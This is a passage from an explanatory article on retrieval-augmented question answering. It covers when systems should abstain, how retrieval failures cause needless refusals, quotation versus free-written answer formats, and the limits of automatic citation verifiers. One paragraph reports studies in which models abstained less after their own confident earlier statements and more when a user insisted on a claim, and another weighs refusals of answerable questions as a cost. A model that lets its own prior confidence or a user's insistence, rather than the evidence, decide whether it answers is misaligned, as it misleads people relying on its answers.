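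That exchange looks good in this test, where more than 70% of the questions lacked sufficient evidence. If only 100 out of 1,000 questions lacked it, and the refusal rates for questions with and without sufficient evidence stayed the same, the two-stage system would avoid about 9 more bad answers and refuse about 108 more answerable questions. A developer therefore needs to know how often the retriever fails before choosing how cautious the system should be.

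In about two-thirds of the two-stage system's needless refusals, the first stage had left out a necessary sentence, so the second stage was right to refuse given the sentences it received. Selecting sentences better would let the system answer more questions without lowering the standard of evidence. Worledge and colleagues found a similar dependence on retrieval in their language-model system, which declined 44 of 300 questions when it had to search for sources and none of 300 when the sources came with the question.

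Current language models can refuse without special training, but they do so less often when a page comes close to the answer than when it leaves the answer out completely. In *CLADE* (2026), models read a page that either left out the answer completely or gave only the broader category it belonged to. Compared with having no page, pages that left the answer out completely raised the refusal rate of three models by an average of 28.5 percentage points, while pages with only the category raised it by 14.7. Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.8% of the time without the category and 55.3% with it, and many of the extra answers were wrong. In one case, all five models tested picked a type of bacterial pneumonia, some with complete confidence. A passage that comes close to the answer is particularly risky in a system with highlights, because it also looks like evidence to the reader.

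Refusals can also depend on factors other than the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered one Gemma model's refusal rate by 31.9 percentage points, although the evidence was inconclusive. Another model refused 41.3 points more often when the user insisted on a claim, possibly because the user had asked it to confirm the claim and it could not.

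Checking a claim in parts may make refusals more precise. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split scientific claims into separate conditions and tested each one for entailment before deciding to support, refute or abstain. Accuracy differed only modestly across six language models, and abstention did more to control errors than the choice of model. For the earlier advice about low-dose aspirin, such a check might show support for the dose but not for the starting week.

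Refusal also withholds some correct answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that models are often right without sufficient context because they answer from memory. A system that requires support would reject those answers, so it would answer a smaller share of questions even if every refusal were justified. That is a loss in a quiz, but a clinician who can't check an answer may be better off without it.

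### What quotation gains and loses

A developer can make answers easier to check instead of rejecting more of them. In a 2024 study with 480 questions and 31 annotators, Worledge and colleagues compared answers that ranged from quotation to free writing. People took longer to check the freer answers but found them more useful. The researchers also recorded how often, and in what way, the citations failed to support everything in a sentence.

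| Form of answer | Sentences without full support | Failures with no citation | Failures with partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined quotations | 9.7% | 68% | 26% |
| Paraphrase | 11.3% | 29% | 59% |
| Condensed restatement | 14.8% | 20% | 67% |
| Free writing based on quotations | 23.8% | 42% | 52% |
| Free writing, citations added later | 56.5% | 68% | 21% |

The last two columns matter because readers can see a missing citation at once but can detect partial support only by comparing the sentence with its sources. Condensed answers fail only somewhat more often than quoted ones, but most of their failures are cases of partial support.

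Among 1,383 citations in the quoted answers, the researchers found only 3 that supported no part of the sentence they were attached to, and all 3 were quotations taken out of context. One answer quoted a website as saying that the right to property in India is "legal right but not a Fundamental Right", but the website was listing statements for students to judge as true or false. When a program added the citations after the answer was written, the faulty ones usually pointed to a source that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it.

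Quoted answers are less useful in several ways. They averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for condensed ones. Among the low-rated quoted answers to questions that needed several sources, just over half contained the facts but not the conclusion. When the question asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, the main problem was the style of the sources. For example, one answer included the phrase "bicameral General Convention" to describe how the Episcopal Church is governed.

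A quotation can also be accurate and about the right subject but leave out the answer. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the television series *30 Rock*, the system quoted a sentence saying that "she" had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy from 2007 to 2012. The actress's name, Elaine Stritch, was elsewhere in the retrieved text.

A mixed format keeps some of the advantages of both quotation and free writing. In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) had a language model copy names, dates and factual statements from its sources, mark where each came from, and join them with its own words. They compared the results with freely written answers that had ordinary citations. The questions, such as who plays the Beast in the different versions of *Beauty and the Beast*, had several right answers.

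Human raters gave the partly quoted answers significantly higher marks for correctness and for how much the citations helped, and slightly lower marks for fluency. Partly quoted answers written by people scored almost perfectly for fluency, so the format doesn't have to be awkward. Copying did have a drawback in the model's *Beauty and the Beast* answer, which included Susan Egan, who played Belle, because her name was in the sentence the model took from the source.

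The raters were also more than twice as fast per word with the partly quoted answers. This somewhat overstates the time saved, because those answers were generally longer and the raters were timed on rating the whole answer, not just on checking its sources.

Some of the gain in quality may come from the examples in the prompts. The partly quoted version used examples similar to each question, while the cited version always used the same four. When Schuster and colleagues gave the cited version similar examples too, its score on an automatic measure of answer quality rose from 43.2 to 48.5, closing about half of the gap to partial quotation's 54.1.

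Worledge and colleagues recommend different formats for different tasks. A lawyer looking for relevant case material can use plain quotations. For a patient who needs a medical record in simple language, the system has to rewrite the source, and an expert should still check the result.

### Shared errors and false sources

An automatic verifier can make the same mistake as the system it checks. Both are usually language models, often trained on similar text, and both can mistake shared words for support. For example, the verifier approved the system's error when it accepted "Daryl" as Daryl's brother.

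The check is still useful despite this risk. The 78.5% rejection rate on SQuAD 2.0 comes from answers that a question-answering system gave to unanswerable questions, so any mistakes the two programs shared have already lowered it. A developer can measure the same rate for another system by having people label a sample of its own answers. A test on random or artificial errors, like the easy examples used for calibration above, will make the verifier look better than it is.

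Verifiers often disagree, but Goo and colleagues argue against relying on a majority vote among them, because combining verifiers with badly set thresholds still doesn't base the result on human judgement. Using several verifiers could catch more errors if a person reviewed everything that any of them flagged, but that person would also have to review many good citations.

The more basic objection is that a supported answer can still be false. Goo and colleagues tested this on 843 yes-or-no questions about the conclusions of medical studies. Their verifier's agreement with the correct conclusions was close to chance (kappa 0.02). They consider this unsurprising, because the verifier checks only whether a passage supports a claim.

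Support checking is still worthwhile. If an answer passes a reliable check but is false, the problem is the source or the choice of source. A hospital, for example, can correct an outdated guideline once instead of correcting each answer that depends on it.

The check also can't detect evidence that the system left out, such as the four documents that contradict the cited one in the earlier treaty example. To find such a conflict, a program would have to compare the answer with everything the system retrieved, a step that Goo and colleagues leave for future work. They advise against using their check as the only safeguard where safety is at stake.
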